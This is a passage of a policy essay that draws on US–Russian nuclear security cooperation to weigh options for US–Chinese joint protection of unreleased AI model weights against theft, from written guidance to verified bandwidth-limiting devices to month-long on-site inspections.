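Even that order may not carry over, because AI secrets are easy to move. A naval fuel store kept the same use, but a company can copy an unreleased model into a building that was open to visitors last month. The two countries may also rank their secrets differently. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Beijing is promoting open-source AI abroad, and a company that publishes its weights has no reason to hide them. It might worry more about its computers, because a visitor to a Chinese data centre could count the chips and notice any that American export rules forbid. The weapons institute at Sarov had this problem with its 16 IBM computers, and its managers feared the US Commerce Department more than they feared Los Alamos.

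The prediction about security services has weaker support. The FSB was growing more powerful in the same years that ministries stopped consulting it early, so it might have objected even if they had consulted it. Xi also has a firmer hold on his government than Yeltsin had, and could perhaps order China's Ministry of State Security to accept a plan it disliked. But the present talks look like the later Russian pattern. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has been arranging the dialogue, while the agencies that would have to judge Chinese visitors have publicly accused Chinese companies of theft.

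A demand for entry might work better than it did in 1999. At that time, the US Energy Department could withhold only money, which hurt Russian scientists but not the officials who controlled access. Washington now controls advanced chips that Chinese companies want, and BigGo Finance reports that it tightened its export limits just before the Shenzhen meeting. If Washington offered to relax those limits in return for visits, Chinese officials would gain something by agreeing. Russia accepted closer monitoring of its uranium sales after the United States had paid $100 million in advance. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks, which should make the talks calmer but would give up this means of persuasion. If the US government thinks its lead depends on chips, it may not want to trade them for visits anyway.

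A small fixed team is harder to assemble for AI than for the Russian Navy's buildings, which needed much the same fences and sensors for years. An AI laboratory changes its software constantly, and four people might not know enough about all of it. Engineers also change jobs often, and several employers and at least two intelligence services would be interested in recruiting one who had spent three years advising a Chinese laboratory. There are already people to choose from. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Brookings' *AI risks from non state actors* comes from a group of American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019 to discuss AI and national security. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American laboratories that worked in Russia, has published a study called *Challenges and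 Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

Trump would have less power over private American AI companies than Putin had over Rosatom. The Russian state owned Rosatom's buildings, and after the Bratislava summit Rosatom's head had to explain delays to Putin. Trump would have to persuade the companies or find a legal way to compel them, and he has said he does not want to regulate AI. Xi could probably put more pressure on Chinese companies. A summit might therefore open more sites in China than in the United States, and Chinese officials would soon complain about the imbalance, as Russian officials did.

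The two countries' own history supports the prediction about a political break. From 1994 American and Chinese nuclear laboratories exchanged visits on securing nuclear material, and by 1998 they had set up a demonstration of cameras, locks and bar codes at an institute in Beijing. They were discussing a trial at a working fuel plant when the Cox committee's accusations of Chinese spying ended the exchange. Talks have proved more durable than laboratory visits. NTI describes a US–Chinese dialogue on nuclear security that has met several times since 2018, most recently at a training centre in Beijing in July 2026. A hotline is also meant to be most useful when relations are bad. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)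 reports that at the September summit the two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

### One laboratory, three kinds of help

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a powerful model that it does not plan to publish. The weights fill two terabytes, and 40 administrators can copy them. The Chinese and US governments both want to keep criminals from stealing the model, and the US government is willing to help.

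They could start by sending general guidance. American specialists might advise the company to cut the number of administrators, require two people to approve any copy, and slow the connection between the model and the outside world. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that although weights can take up terabytes, copying them is trivial for someone with unlimited access. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, a thief could send out two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, in about 27 minutes. At a million bits a second, it would take about 185 days, which would give somebody more time to notice. The limit would not stop anyone from carrying out a disk, and though it would suit a model that only the company's own staff used, it probably would not suit one that served millions of customers.

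The Americans would learn almost nothing about the company from sending this advice, beyond what its questions revealed. The advice would work equally well in California. Some American officials would still object to helping a competitor at all, and some Chinese engineers would search the document for a trick. The nearest nuclear case is the Americans' work helping Rostekhnadzor, Russia's civilian regulator, draft regulations. That work needed no access to secret buildings and continued after Russia stopped the site upgrades in 2014.

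At the next level, the Chinese company would install the protection itself and prove to the Americans that it had done so. The two sides might agree on a simple device that cannot carry more than a million bits a second. The company could buy ten, let the Americans choose nine to take home and examine, and install the last one on camera. To show that the video was new, the company could film an object the Americans had sent that morning, like the airline baggage tags at Sarov. Timing a large outgoing test file would prove less, because a dishonest company could deliberately send it slowly.

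The Americans would learn from this that the device was genuine and plugged in, but not whether the weights were behind it or whether another cable left the building. A second cable is the more likely problem, and it need not involve dishonesty. Researchers tired of the slow connection might quietly add a fast one, much as workers at one Russian site left a gate open to avoid the combination locks.

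This arrangement is close to the assurances that American and Russian laboratories worked out in 1995. American auditors would be the most likely to object, saying that they could not judge a building nobody had entered. Chinese security officers would have less reason to object if they trusted the device. The nuclear record is fairly encouraging, because the Energy Department eventually made progress on difficult buildings by accepting remote video. However, American companies would have to give China the same proof, whereas Russia never asked Los Alamos for video of its vaults in exchange for funding.

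At the third level, American engineers would spend a month inside the company. They could trace the cables, question the administrators and stage a mock theft, which would give them a good chance of finding the forgotten connection. They would also learn which administrators could copy the weights, which alarms worked and how quickly anyone responded, and they might overhear how the company trained its model. Chinese counterintelligence would object to the visit, as would American counterintelligence when a Chinese team asked to spend a month at OpenAI. The companies would also object, since Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict what invited American evaluators may see or publish.

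The Russian warhead assembly plants, the closest match, stayed closed despite years of pressure, a presidential summit and a tour of the equivalent American plant in Texas. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would require still more openness, because American and Chinese staff would work on the same models every day. The nuclear record has no example of two rivals sharing a weapons laboratory. Access is more promising at new, empty buildings, such as the Mayak store before any plutonium arrived. Foreign engineers could inspect a new data centre just as freely before anyone loaded a model.

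### Whether equals would help each other at all

A sceptic could accept all these predictions and still think joint hardening pointless. Russia let Americans into its nuclear sites when it was poor and ended most of the cooperation once it could fund the work itself. China does not need American money, and each country would gain from stealing the other's models. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Someone who believes that has no reason to help secure a Chinese laboratory unless its weak security endangers the United States more than its success does. According to RAND, a technical lead of even a few months could be valuable if AI progress speeds up.

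In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), a former US national security adviser recalls the joint statement of November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He writes that hardly any reasonable person would disagree with it, but that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. American companies do not even work with one another against distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which proposes clearer competition law as a remedy. Two rival countries will find it harder to cooperate than these companies, which share a country and a common rival.

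But the sceptic's argument does not account for 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests. They were roughly equal in nuclear strength, neither was receiving aid from the other, and they had agreed beforehand what each side would measure. The nuclear lock is weaker evidence about equals, because the United States was well ahead in the early 1960s and shared the idea without a bargain. But it also dealt with a narrow problem, and the Americans could choose what to reveal. American and Chinese officials could set similar limits on written guidance and perhaps on agreed proof. They could not do so for foreign staff inside a laboratory, because nobody can settle in advance what an observant engineer will notice in a month. On the evidence from Russia, the sceptic is probably right about long visits but wrong about more limited cooperation.

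### Whether each country could simply protect its own

Another objection is that both countries need better security but have no reason to involve foreigners. War on the Rocks (2025) argues for protecting American laboratories from Chinese and Russian theft. One attack it describes worked out the structure of a small AI model from the power its hardware used. AI Frontiers suggests keeping the most valuable weights in purpose-built, fortress-like data centres. The United States could build these without China's help, and China has the engineers and money to do the same, so neither would have to show a rival where its defences were weak.

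This argument is very strong for the leading laboratories. A national programme would also survive a political crisis that sent every foreign engineer home. Parallel work can still be joint hardening if the two governments promise each other to do it. They could agree on a standard and apply it separately, without exchanging visitors.

With separate programmes, neither government would know whether the other had kept its promise, much as the Americans have known little about conditions inside Russian nuclear sites since 2014. The American government would not know whether criminals could steal an unreleased Chinese model and use it against American hospitals or power stations, and China would have the same doubt about models in California. How much that matters depends on how dangerous the unreleased models are and how many of them their owners will soon publish anyway. Separate programmes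 are enough if the danger is small, but if it is large, each government has reason to ask the other for some proof, and the agreed devices and videos would reveal far fewer of its own secrets than a visit.
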